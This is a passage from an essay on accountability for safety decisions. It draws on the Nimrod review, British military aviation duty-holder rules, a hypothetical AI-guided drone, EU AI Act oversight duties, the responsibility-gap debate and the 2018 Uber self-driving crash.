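| Leader of the MOD's Nimrod team | Signed off the project without reasonable care |
| Head of air vehicle, MOD | Handed the whole project to an inexperienced official |
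| Safety manager, MOD | Assessed hazards carelessly and covered up his mistakes |
| Chief airworthiness engineer, BAE Systems | Planned and managed the work badly and concealed that it was incomplete |
| Task leader, BAE Systems | Did not admit to large gaps in the analysis |
| Flight systems manager, BAE Systems | Was prepared to let the customer be misled |
| Task manager, QinetiQ | Signed off reports, or approved their signing off, without reading them |
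| Technical assurance manager, QinetiQ | Failed to prevent an improper sign-off |

The list shows that responsibility for the safety case was fragmented but not absent. Each person answers for something specific, and nobody answers for the whole disaster. The list also shows that delegating work did not remove accountability for it. Haddon-Cave thought that the safety manager should never have had to run the project with so little supervision, so he criticised both the manager, for doing it badly, and the officer who had delegated it to him.

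The US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 declined to assign individual blame, and one of its chairmen said later that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission. Thompson thinks this weakened its recommendations. The report lists information that was not shared and operations that were not launched, but does not identify who failed to share or launch them, so readers would not know which jobs to redesign. On this argument, an inquiry should establish who did what even if its purpose is not to punish anyone.

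Haddon-Cave was more lenient towards the officers who supervised Baber. He attributed their lack of oversight to the system, because the ministry had deliberately made team leaders independent, one officer oversaw about 25 teams, and the audits had been favourable. He accepted that pressure and distraction partly explained Baber's failures too, but did not think they excused them. The distinction is reasonable, because Baber had the safety case in front of him and his supervisors did not. But it depends on how much an overstretched person could fairly be expected to notice, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

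### Where an inquiry starts counting

The review's harshest critics argue that it blamed the wrong generation. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, on a website about David Hill's books on military airworthiness, traces the failings to a 1987 supply policy. It says that audits and reports warned senior officers about the effects throughout the 1990s, and that Haddon-Cave disregarded this evidence when he dated the decline from 1998. A companion page, *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, contrasts Cowan with an earlier Chief Engineer whom Haddon-Cave praised. It says this Chief Engineer was in post during three consecutive 28% cuts to the direct airworthiness budget. If each cut applied to what remained after the previous one, about 37% of the budget was left.

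Some of this criticism goes too far. Haddon-Cave took evidence from Cowan, Pledger and Baber and quotes all three, the first two at length, although the companion page says the people named had no right of reply. He also traced the design flaws back to about 1969 and described how spending cuts and deferred bills had built up during the 1990s, so he did not treat 1998 as the start of every problem. In *Normalisation of Deviance*, Pennington noted that the review sat in MOD premises with some staff on loan from the ministry, but thought that its conclusions and its naming of the incompetent left no doubt about its independence.

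Some of the review's own evidence supports the critics' main point. In July 1998, before the big reorganisation began, an official team reported on the Nimrod fleet. It warned of low staffing, declining experience and an attempt to keep up old levels of activity with far fewer people, and said that other surveys had found the same over the previous two years. At least part of the decline therefore happened during what Haddon-Cave called the "golden period" for airworthiness. This makes 1998 look less like a turning point, though it does not establish that the 1987 policy caused the decline.

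The date chosen for the start of the decline largely determines whom an inquiry names. If the decline began in 1998, Cowan and Pledger were in charge during its decisive years. But if it began in 1987, they were two in a long succession of officers who presided over it, including some praised as guardians of safety. Cowan would still have to explain why he set his target without assessing the risk, but he would look less like the person who caused the problem.

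The date when the neglect of safety began matters much less for people accountable for a particular act. An adviser who approves a report without reading it has failed in his job whether the ministry began to neglect safety in 1987, in 1998 or not at all. Naming people after an accident is therefore most reliable for specific approvals and least reliable for a slow decline to which many office-holders contributed.

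It also tends to favour people who did nothing. The critics say Baber should have inherited a continuous safety case task, and that by commissioning one he did more than his predecessors. According to Haddon-Cave, safety cases were required only from September 2002, so the predecessors may not have broken any rule. Even so, an inquiry will find far less evidence about a project that nobody started than about a badly run one, which leaves contracts, minutes and signatures.

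### Naming people beforehand

Thompson proposes naming the people accountable before the next failure instead of relying on an inquiry to find them afterwards. An investigation should separate faults in an organisation's structure from individuals' mistakes. The organisation should then appoint particular people to oversee the structure and make or recommend changes. If these overseers neglect their duty, everyone knows whom to blame, even if the next disaster is again the work of many hands. Thompson acknowledges the irony that this creates more hands, though with more precisely defined duties. Under the British reforms that followed the Nimrod review, accountable people are also appointed in advance.

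Cowan's case suggests that naming an accountable person is not enough. In a letter in April 1999, the Defence Secretary delegated to him authority for the safety and airworthiness of military aircraft, and told him to take immediate steps if he became aware of any practice that might compromise them. But the ministry had not told him to assess the safety effects of reorganising and cutting costs, and he did not assess them.

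Since April 2000, the month Cowan announced his target, civil nuclear sites in Britain have had to assess and control organisational changes that might affect safety. The MOD introduced a similar requirement only in 2006. Haddon-Cave held that responsible leaders should have made an assessment even without such a rule, and he was probably right. But under the nuclear rule, Cowan would have had to produce one before the cuts began, and the people carrying them out could have asked to see it.

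## Rules that keep a named person accountable

British military flying now has named people, called aviation duty holders, who are accountable for safety before anything goes wrong. The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1020*, part of the rulebook that followed the Nimrod accident, sets out who they are, what powers they have and where their accountability ends. The latest version, Issue 13, dates from November 2024.

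The rules vary in how binding they are. Duty holders must follow the regulations. They should also follow the "acceptable means of compliance", unless the regulator agrees to another method. The rest is guidance, including some of the protections a duty holder needs most.

### Choosing the duty holders

Each service has duty holders at three levels. The head of the service is automatically the senior duty holder and appoints the others by name. An operating duty holder is a two-star officer, such as an air vice-marshal, who owns the safety case for each type of aircraft in a defined area. A delivery duty holder usually commands an air station and answers for the flying there. Delivery and operating duty holders have the right to go directly to the duty holder above them. All of them answer, through this chain, to the Secretary of State for Defence, so they have the forum that Bovens's definition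 of accountability requires.

Operating and delivery duty holders must formally accept their responsibilities, and the MAA must endorse each nominee. The service must send the MAA an argument, supported by evidence, that the nominee is competent. Nominees must have supervised flying as a squadron leader or wing commander, or the equivalent, and should complete a safety course before they start. The MAA traces the emphasis on experience to the Nimrod review. For a time, a supply officer managed the leader of the Nimrod team, and such an officer would be very unlikely to qualify as a duty holder under these rules.

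Duty holders come from the flying side of the service, so they need engineers to advise them. Each appoints a chief air engineer and a manager who keeps the aircraft fit to fly. A separate official, the Type Airworthiness Authority, is personally accountable for the airworthiness of the design.

The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1210* determines which duty holder owns a risk. Staff rate each risk by the severity and likely frequency of its worst credible outcome. A delivery duty holder owns low risks, an operating duty holder owns medium and high ones, and the senior duty holder owns very high ones. The owner can ask someone else to manage a risk but remains accountable for it. A new duty holder should review every existing risk that could credibly kill someone and be personally content that each is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable.

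### The power to stop

Duty holders should stop routine flying if they find a risk to life that is not "demonstrably" tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to fly. Inconclusive evidence about a serious danger, like the evidence Joe Kilminster reported before the Challenger launch, is therefore a reason to stop.

Operating duty holders should also have "all the levers necessary" to manage risk to life. These would have to include some control over money, staff, training and the flying programme, though the article does not list them.

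Accountability in the scheme has tended to follow authority, though not smoothly. The Military Aviation Authority's *Notification of Authorized Amendment (MAA-NAA-15/26)* (2015) shifted duty holders' accountability towards safe operation and away from airworthiness and maintenance, because they had no authority over the standards of that work. *NAA 17/06* (2017) then spelled out their responsibilities for keeping aircraft airworthy in service. Issue 13 makes them legally accountable for maintenance too, but where an accredited organisation does the work, they mainly oversee it.

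The chain of duty holders runs parallel to the ordinary chain of command. Commanders decide what to fly and where, but they may not direct or try to influence duty holders' safety decisions. The Military Aviation Authority hopes for "beneficial tension" between safety and delivery.

The two chains are only partly separate. The separation appears only in the guidance, and the same officer often belongs to both. A group captain may answer to one superior for the number of sorties and to another, or even the same one, for their safety. At the top, the head of the service wants aircraft in the air and is also the senior duty holder, so one person has to handle any tension between the two roles. A duty holder can cite the rule when a superior applies pressure, but the rule doesn't cover who writes that duty holder's annual report or decides on promotion.

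### An overruled objection

Duty holders depend on organisations they do not control, such as the team that buys equipment and the people who run the airfield. A duty holder who thinks one of these organisations' plans would undermine safe flying should challenge the plan and record any substantive objection in both the annual budget process and the safety case. The objection should stay visible there, including to the MAA, for as long as it stands.

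Somebody may still overrule the accountable person. If this happens in the budget process, a named and authorised person of at least two-star rank, or the civilian equivalent, should take responsibility for the decision and have it formally recorded. Overruling the accountable person "cannot oblige" her to accept any resulting risk to life.

Suppose the budget holder refuses to spend £3 million on a safer sensor. If he could also make the duty holder accept the risk, he would save the money and she would answer for any accident. Under this last provision, he answers for the refusal and she can restrict the flying, so he has to weigh £3 million against losing some of the aircraft's use.

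It also makes a refusal more effective than Allan McDonald's was at Thiokol, where the company got someone else to sign. The British services could try replacing a duty holder who refused, but the MAA would have to endorse the successor, who would inherit the recorded objection and have to explain accepting a risk that a qualified predecessor had rejected. This deters the services from replacing the duty holder, though it does not protect the career of the person who refused.

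### When a commander goes beyond the limits

Duty holders set an "operating envelope", the limits within which they have judged an aircraft safe to use. These include its approved roles, the technical conditions of its release to service and the training of its crews. An operational commander can use the aircraft as he sees fit within the envelope, subject to the laws of war and his own orders. The duty holder remains accountable for risks such as mechanical failure, while the operational chain of command deals with the danger from enemy action.

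If the commander wants to go outside the envelope and has time to plan, he should ask the duty holder about the risk, possible precautions and alternatives. If she concludes that the flight would be safe enough, she may extend the envelope, and she then owns the risk. If she will not extend it, he can still order the flight, but he then accepts the risk to life and must record and justify his decision. In an emergency, he can act first and explain his decision to her as soon as possible. The Military Aviation Authority considers 72 hours the longest reasonable delay in all but the most exceptional cases.

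A duty holder who seriously disagrees can take the matter to the commander of the national contingent or to the Chief of Joint Operations. Any of the three can refer it to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces.

This is consistent with the principle that nobody can transfer accountability, because the commander makes a new decision rather than taking over the duty holder's. The duty holder still answers for the limits she set and the advice she gave.

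The drawback of this arrangement is that the commander does not need any of the experience that the MAA requires of a duty holder, and he may not have to justify the risk until after people have been exposed to it. Giving the duty holder a veto would be worse, however, because she may know little about the soldiers who will die if the aircraft stays on the ground.

Newer rules for the whole of British defence are stricter. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Safety Function Operating Model* (2026), which took effect in September, requires staff to escalate a risk to the Secretary of State if they cannot make it tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The activity should then stop unless ministers have already endorsed an overwhelming operational need for it. RA 1020 does not require that endorsement. A commander might reconcile the two sets of rules by arguing that an urgent mission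 makes the risk tolerable, since RA 1210 lets the importance of the task affect what counts as tolerable, but this leaves much to the commander's own judgement of urgency.

### A cargo drone in dust

Suppose the army buys a cargo drone heavy enough to kill anyone it lands on. A new image-recognition module scans for people below and steers the drone away from them. It misses a person in the landing area once in 2,000 times in clear air and once in 50 times in dust. Somebody is in the landing area on one approach in ten.

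The manufacturer has tested the module only in clear air. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) covers software that, like this module, affects an aircraft's flight path. It calls for clear performance targets for the conditions of use and evidence that matches the risk of failure. If the module replaces a remote pilot who used to watch the landing area on camera, the project team must consider whether the existing target for that task is still acceptable. The notice also recommends that early machine-learning models stay fixed once in use, and warns that no one can test an AI system in every foreseeable condition.

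The operating duty holder therefore approves landings in clear air only. She answers for that limit and for relying on the manufacturer's tests. The Type Airworthiness Authority answers for accepting the design. If the duty holder had approved the drone for all weather based on tests in clear air, she would have to answer for that as well.

A later trial shows that dust raises the risk. If the fleet makes 600 landings a year, the expected number of people hit each year is 600 × 1/10 × 1/2,000, or 0.03, in clear air and 600 × 1/10 × 1/50, or 1.2, in dust. Under RA 1210, the death of one member of the public counts as much as the deaths of three people working on the flight, so who owns the risk also depends on who is near the landing area.

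| Conditions | Expected accidents | Owner if only soldiers unloading the drone are nearby | Owner if civilians are nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | One in 33 years | Delivery duty holder (low risk) | Operating duty holder (medium risk) |
| Dust | 1.2 a year | Operating duty holder (high risk) | Senior duty holder (very high risk) |

The delivery duty holder who runs the trial cannot accept the risk of landing in dust, however confident he is in his pilots. He is accountable for stopping such landings and referring the matter to his superiors.

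The operating duty holder asks for a £3 million radar that can detect people through dust, but the procurement team wants to postpone the purchase for a year. She objects in writing, and a named two-star officer overrules her. He is now accountable for the delay, and she keeps the ban on landing in dust in place.

Six months later, dust surrounds a patrol that is cut off from its base. Its commander wants 40 deliveries in three days. Each landing has a 1 in 500 chance of hitting someone, so the chance of at least one accident in 40 landings is nearly 8%, compared with 0.2% in clear air. The duty holder suggests posting guards to keep people away, so that somebody is in the landing area on only one approach in 100, which would cut the chance to about 0.8%.

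If she thinks that is good enough for such an urgent task, she extends the envelope and is accountable for the risk. Suppose instead that the patrol cannot spare any guards and she refuses to extend the envelope. The commander orders the flights, records his reasons and accepts the risk. On the second day, the drone lands on a soldier and kills him.

The commander must explain to the inquiry why the deliveries were worth an 8% chance of an accident like this one, and neither he nor anyone else can claim that the module made the decision. If he had time to ask for advice but didn't, he must answer for that too. The duty holder must show that she told him about the error rate and that her figures were sound. The two-star officer must explain why the radar could wait, and the manufacturer must answer for the accuracy of its tests.

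The rules do not settle every case. Suppose a neglected rotor fails during one of the flights, for reasons unrelated to dust. Read literally, RA 1020 ends the duty holder's accountability for operating risk as soon as the commander orders an activity outside her limits. It would be fairer to make the commander accountable only for the risk his order added, and to keep the duty holder accountable for the rotor. Otherwise a duty holder could escape accountability for months of poor maintenance because a commander once ordered a flight in bad weather.

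### Named roles for military AI

The drone's duty holder would be accountable for its safety whether or not it used AI. British defence has added other roles specifically for AI. Its main AI policy, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024), applies to every defence project that includes AI. The policy is based on "meaningful human control", from which the ministry derives human responsibility and accountability. The government also told Parliament, in the ministry's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, that accountability for military effects can never pass to a machine.

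After the policy came out, each organisation within the Ministry of Defence nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Another nominated person makes sure that everyone in the organisation who works with AI is qualified for their role, and must consult the senior officer about training. These officials oversee the organisation's arrangements for AI, while a duty holder accepts the risks of a particular activity. In the drone example, the AI officer might have to explain why nobody in the organisation knew how to test image recognition, but the duty holder or the commander would still be accountable for the landing.

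JSP 936 is also less final than the flying rules. Its cover note calls it an "aiming point" because many supporting tools were still in development. A team that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply. That is sensible for office software, but under the flying rules a duty holder who cannot show that a flight is safe enough has to stop it. JSP 936 is an internal policy, so it does not by itself make an AI officer liable to prosecution or for damages, although the general law still applies.

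### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, but it has similar rules for civilian AI that it classes as high-risk, such as software that controls a safety function in a gas network.

Article 14 requires the company that develops the system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves strangely, interpret its output and resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. They must also be able to ignore or reverse the output and to stop the system.

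Article 26 covers use of the system by a "deployer", such as the gas company. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think using the system as instructed could create a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the supplier and the authorities. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them.

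The Act does not make the overseer personally liable. Its fines, which for these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, fall on suppliers and deployers. A self-employed person who uses such a system at work could be both deployer and overseer. A careless employee may still face dismissal, a claim for damages or prosecution under national law. Under the Act, a company must provide oversight as a safeguard, but it need not name one person who answers for each decision.

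Companies do not have to comply with these articles yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems such as the gas controller, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as lifts.

### Seven conditions for fair accountability

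It is fair to hold someone fully accountable for a safety decision only if they had no good excuse for getting it wrong. The rules should therefore prevent each likely excuse from arising.

| Excuse | Condition | British aviation duty holder | Overseer under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Someone else was deciding" | One name per decision | One owner for each risk | Several people may share oversight |
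| "I couldn't stop it" | Authority | Can stop routine flying | Can override or stop the system |
| "Nobody told me" | Information | Safety case, expert advisers and warning of budget changes | System must let the overseer understand its limits |
| "I had no time to check" | Time | Must review risks on taking over, but with no minimum period | No minimum period |
| "I couldn't afford the remedy" | Resources | Should have all necessary levers | Must have "necessary support" |
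| "They would have replaced me" | Protected right to refuse | Nobody can oblige acceptance of a risk, but the job is not protected | Can reject the output, but the job is not protected |
| "That isn't what I agreed to" | Record | Formal acceptance, risk register and recorded objections | System's logs |

Each decision has one accountable person, but more than one person can be accountable for an accident. In the drone example, several people answered for different decisions that contributed to the same death. When two officers must both approve a launch, each approval is a separate decision, and each officer is accountable for their own.

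The main weakness in both sets of rules is how they handle the time a new duty holder needs to review inherited risks. If a new duty holder inherits 60 risks and needs two hours to understand each, the review will take 15 eight-hour days. Someone who also has an air station to run may be tempted to sign after reading only the summaries. A rule that reserved those 15 days, or left the predecessor in charge until the review was complete, would improve accountability more than requiring another signature.

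A record is useful only if it shows what the person knew and why they made the decision. A log may show that an operator accepted a machine's advice at 14:03, but not whether the operator understood it.

If someone lacks one of these conditions, whoever withheld it is accountable for its absence. A manager who gives an operator ten seconds to judge each alarm should be accountable for that time limit. RA 1020 applies this idea to officials who refuse money and to commanders who exceed the limits, and employers could apply it to staffing and working hours.

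### Budgets and audits

The duty holder's control of resources is the most doubtful part of the British scheme. An operating duty holder may be accountable for flying from an airfield whose runway a second organisation maintains with money controlled by a third. The duty holder's right to stop flying helps, but it does not get the runway repaired. Using that right for every neglected facility would soon ground most aircraft, so the duty holder has a strong incentive to judge the risk tolerable.

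A small budget does not make a risk acceptable, because what is reasonably practicable does not depend on what a particular officer can afford. If the duty holder has £100,000 and a worthwhile repair costs £1 million, the ministry should provide the rest or stop the activity.

The Ministry of Defence's new operating model moves in that direction. Senior leaders must escalate a risk when they lack the means or money to control it, and must not delay escalation by trying to settle the funding locally. But under the same section, they must first balance priorities within their existing authority. An official who wants to postpone a difficult request could easily cite that instruction. The senior safety committee cannot decide the matter either, because it can challenge leaders but cannot allocate funds.

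Recent audits support these doubts. The *DSA Annual Assurance Report April 2025* (2026) covers the year to March 2026 and comes from the Defence Safety Authority, the independent regulator that includes the MAA. It found that long-term underinvestment in the air force's buildings and equipment was making it harder for duty holders to manage risk. Across defence, organisations that maintained buildings did not always hold the budgets for them, and responsibility was often split among duty holders, military commands, the infrastructure organisation and those who controlled funding.

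Duty holders cannot control some risks, however much they spend. Most aviation duty holders listed a mid-air collision among their five greatest risks, and they were particularly worried about small drones. Reported near misses have risen significantly as civilians fly more drones. A duty holder can change routes and train crews, but has no authority over a hobbyist flying a drone outside the airfield.

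The Defence Safety Authority also found failures within UK defence. The MAA stopped all crewed flying at one unit after finding problems with the safety of the operating environment and with the checks that units and their headquarters made on themselves. The regulator's power to intervene is reassuring, but the duty holders were supposed to find and correct such problems first. In the army, officials struggled to work out who should be the duty holder for some parachuting. Several organisations introducing small drones had little experience of aviation, and across defence some new equipment entered service although nobody had demonstrated that its risks were as low as reasonably practicable. The duty holder in the invented drone example, who tests carefully and sets firm limits, may therefore be better prepared than many real ones.

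The regulator had reported significant concerns about the navy's submarines a year earlier, but now saw progress at all three levels of duty holder, after sustained pressure from regulators and attention from leaders. The air force received a "moderate" rating for safety, while the navy and army were both rated "limited". The ratings describe the regulator's confidence in each organisation's safety arrangements and don't measure how many accidents duty holders have prevented.

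The regulator, the Defence Safety Authority, asked for caution about changing the scheme because it had evolved through experience and formal inquiries. It had warned in its *DSA annual assurance report April 2023 to March 2024* that effective duty holding might come under challenge. The Authority published its latest report on 27 August 2026, five days before the ministry's new operating model added a fourth kind of duty holder, the executive duty holder, above the senior one. Executive duty holders may include the Chief of the Defence Staff and the National Armaments Director, who have far more influence over money than the head of an air station. The new role also adds a step between the people who know the aircraft and the minister who ultimately answers for it. The regulator has yet to audit the new arrangement.

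## Answering for a machine's recommendation

A signer with authority, time and good advice can still approve a program's recommendation with no way to tell that it is wrong. People normally blame someone for a harm because that person controlled what happened and knew enough to prevent it. A program that learned its rules from data can reduce both the signer's control and the signer's knowledge.

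### From control and knowledge to a responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gives the standard statement of these two conditions. Someone is responsible for an outcome only if they know the particular facts and can freely choose among suitable alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who meets the conditions, because it describes what the machine will do. A man who burns his house down while using a candle normally is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is to blame, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

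Sometimes nobody meets the conditions. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars. A sandstorm hides the ground, radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody would blame the technician, and society bears the cost. Now suppose the vehicle steers itself, using what it has learned from the ground it has crossed to judge which terrain is easy, and it too falls into a hole. The technician gave no command, and the programmer can say the software was sound and the vehicle relied on data it had gathered after landing.

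Matthias's general argument has five premises:

1. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. With an ordinary machine, either the operator or the manufacturer meets both conditions.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while people are using it, so neither of them can predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
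4. Neither of them can then fairly be blamed for what it does.
5. People will go on using such machines.

It follows that machines will cause more and more harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) made a similar argument about autonomous weapons and added that blaming the machine is no solution, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, whereas Matthias thought it unrealistic to expect people to give up learning machines.

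It is doubtful that people are blameless for a particular error just because they could not predict it. One of Matthias's own examples is software that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, for use where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers made it prone to false alarms because missed cancers are more dangerous. Nobody can predict which healthy patients will get a false diagnosis, but everyone involved knows that some will. It is fair to ask whoever introduces the software whether the rate of false diagnoses is acceptable and whether patients get a second test. A British duty holder likewise accepts a risk without knowing who will be hurt. Matthias partly concedes the point in a footnote, where he says a company might be responsible for selling self-adjusting lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

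The premise about learning also fits some machines better than others. Matthias had in mind systems that learn by trial and error while in use, so that errors are part of how they learn. One example is the software controlling 16 lifts in a 90-storey tower, which must adapt when a week-long conference opens on the 34th floor. But engineers can stop a program from learning once it enters service, as the Military Aviation Authority recommends for early machine-learning models in aircraft.

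Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that large models are opaque even to their developers, because they contain too many connections to inspect and rely on patterns that no human wrote down. Developers may also retrain a model every few weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing the previous version. Keeping a program fixed prevents surprises from retraining, but because the program is still opaque, it can fail in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed.

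The responsibility gap exists, but it is narrower than Matthias suggests. It covers failures that competent testing would have missed and that nobody had reason to suspect. Even then, the signer has to explain the decision. For example, nobody would blame the technician for losing the vehicle on Mars, but NASA would ask what she could see and why she kept driving.

### Meaningful human control

One reply is to allow only systems that remain under "meaningful human control". Wood (2026) traces the phrase to Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, who used it in 2013 when calling on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. Moyes and his colleagues said little about what such control required. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it, tracking and tracing.

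Suppose a program recommends whether a chemical plant should keep running. It meets the tracking condition if its recommendations respond to the facts and moral reasons that matter to the people in charge. If a maintenance crew is working beside a tank, for example, the program should be quicker to recommend a shutdown. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the program to understand what it can do and that others may justifiably hold that person responsible for its effects.

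Neither condition requires a human to approve every action, and such approval would not satisfy either one. According to Wood and Rebera, a human in the loop may lack real control because the person does not understand the system, cannot follow all its steps, is too slow to intervene (as in high-frequency trading), or is too inclined to trust it.

Wood objects to the tracking condition with the example of a thermostat that learns to keep his office at a temperature that feels right to him. One day he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, although a colleague whose medical condition makes cold dangerous is about to visit. The thermostat has not responded to his moral reason for keeping the room warm. Wood says it was still under his control and he simply forgot about his colleague. He concludes that people can control a system by setting limits before they switch it on,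 even if they cannot intervene afterwards.

The example shows that a system can fail to track someone's reasons through that person's own fault. It is still sensible to demand tracking from designers, since a thermostat that could detect visitors would be safer. But Wood's emphasis on limits set in advance is more useful for allocating accountability. The manager who decides that the plant's program may be used only when no maintenance crew is on site has more control over what happens than an operator who later approves its recommendations one by one.

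If nobody understands an opaque program well enough, a company cannot satisfy the tracing condition by declaring that the program's results trace back to a chosen employee. It would have to restrict the program to uses that somebody does understand, or not use it at all.

### Accepting blame in advance

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that before anyone uses an autonomous weapon, a person of sufficiently high standing should volunteer to take responsibility for whatever it does, even for harms they did nothing to cause. If nobody suitable volunteers, nobody may use the weapon. The same proposal could apply to the program at the chemical plant, with a director as the volunteer.

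A practical advantage of the proposal is that a director with a career and a reputation to lose will want to see the test results before volunteering. If every director refuses, the workers have reason to doubt that the program is safe.

But agreeing to be blamed does not make a person blameworthy, because blameworthiness depends on what the person did and knew. If a woman promises to take the blame for anything her brother does in her car, and he runs someone over, her promise may oblige her to pay the victim, but a judge who knew the facts would not convict her of dangerous driving.

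But she did lend the car, and if she knew her brother was drunk, she deserves blame for lending it, whether or not she promised anything. Similarly, a director who volunteers after reading that the program misses one gas leak in five is to blame for allowing its use. A director who read reassuring results from thorough tests is not to blame for a failure the tests could not have found, although she has agreed to explain it, to compensate the victims if her company will not, and perhaps to resign.

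Accepting responsibility in advance can therefore create accountability and liability, which people can settle by agreement, but it cannot close a gap in blame. It may also invite abuse, because a company could pay someone well to take the blame while giving them no say over the program. This risk is a reason to require fair conditions of appointment, such as authority and information, before anyone's acceptance counts.

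### The moral crumple zone

Companies do not need an employee to volunteer to take responsibility if the public will blame the nearest one anyway. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the news coverage of them. She found that responsibility could fall on a person who had little control over the system. Elish compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology.

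In the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the operators made serious mistakes, but a light on their control panel had misled them. The light went out when the control system sent a valve the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, when it was actually stuck open.

The idea is easy to overuse, since an operator with limited control may still have behaved badly. *This morning's Observer column*, a newspaper commentary, likens the safety driver of an Uber test car to the Three Mile Island operators, but the details of the Uber case only partly support the comparison.

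### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system hit and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, the only person in the car, was there to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reported in November 2019 that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system never recognised her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside crossings. Its classification of her switched between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would walk into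 the car's path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second at that point to avoid braking for false alarms. The company had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving.

Vasquez had been looking down at a phone for much of the journey and looked up about a second before the impact. Records showed a television programme was streaming to her phone. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it and had been looking at work messages on another device.

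Vasquez could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. At about 43 miles an hour, the car covered about 108 metres in the 5.6 seconds between its sensors detecting Herzberg and the impact. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 55 metres to stop. At night a person would have seen Herzberg later than the sensors did, but that left a margin of about 50 metres. By the time Vasquez looked up, the car was less than 20 metres from Herzberg.

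The NTSB named the test driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its test drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Some months before the crash, the company had gone from two people per car to one. It had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely checked the recordings. It had no safety manager or separate safety division.

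In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez, the only person charged, for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family.

Vasquez was more than a crumple zone, because she was at fault by the ordinary conditions of control and knowledge. She had a brake pedal and knew that her job was to watch the road, but she looked away for long periods.

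But other people also met those conditions. Someone at Uber chose the one-second delay, someone switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, and someone decided that one person could do a job previously done by two. They made these decisions deliberately, with days or weeks to consider them, and the company should have known the danger well. The criminal case dealt only with the driver, who had seconds to react. A prosecutor may have had good reasons for this, since it is easier to prove that a driver looked at a phone than that a particular manager's decision caused a death. The result still fits Elish's description, because the one employee in the car was the only one to answer in court.

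### Moving liability away from the driver's seat

Britain has chosen a different rule for cars that the government has authorised to drive themselves. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge" while the self-driving feature is on. This person cannot be guilty of an offence arising from how the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. They remain responsible for other matters, such as insurance, and must stay fit to drive. If the car asks them to take over, they become responsible for the driving again once the time allowed runs out.

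An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the software developer, has to answer for how a self-driving car drives. It must show the competence and money to keep the car safe and legal. If the car breaks traffic rules, the government can fine the company, order it to fix the problem or withdraw the authorisation. Victims do not have to prove who was at fault, because an earlier law, from 2018, requires the insurer to pay them and then lets it recover the money from whoever was responsible.

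Under the Act, a nominated individual within the company also answers for the safety information it gives the government. A company commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds what it should disclose, and the crime is more serious if someone is then killed or badly hurt. The nominated individual can also be guilty, but has a defence if they took reasonable precautions. This role is much narrower than a British aviation duty holder's. A nominated individual only has to report a dangerous braking delay truthfully, whereas a duty holder would have to decide whether the car could go on the road.

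The Act would probably not have helped Vasquez. It counts a car as driving itself only if nobody has to monitor it or its surroundings so that they can intervene immediately, and Vasquez's job was to monitor the car. The distinction is sensible, because it stops companies from selling a car as self-driving while relying on its owner to catch its mistakes. But test drivers, and anyone else employed to supervise an unreliable machine, remain subject to the ordinary law.

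Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but most of the scheme needs detailed regulations before it can operate. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, and on that timetable no user-in-charge can rely on the immunity yet. It aimed to start small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services in spring 2026.

### Whether accountability makes people check

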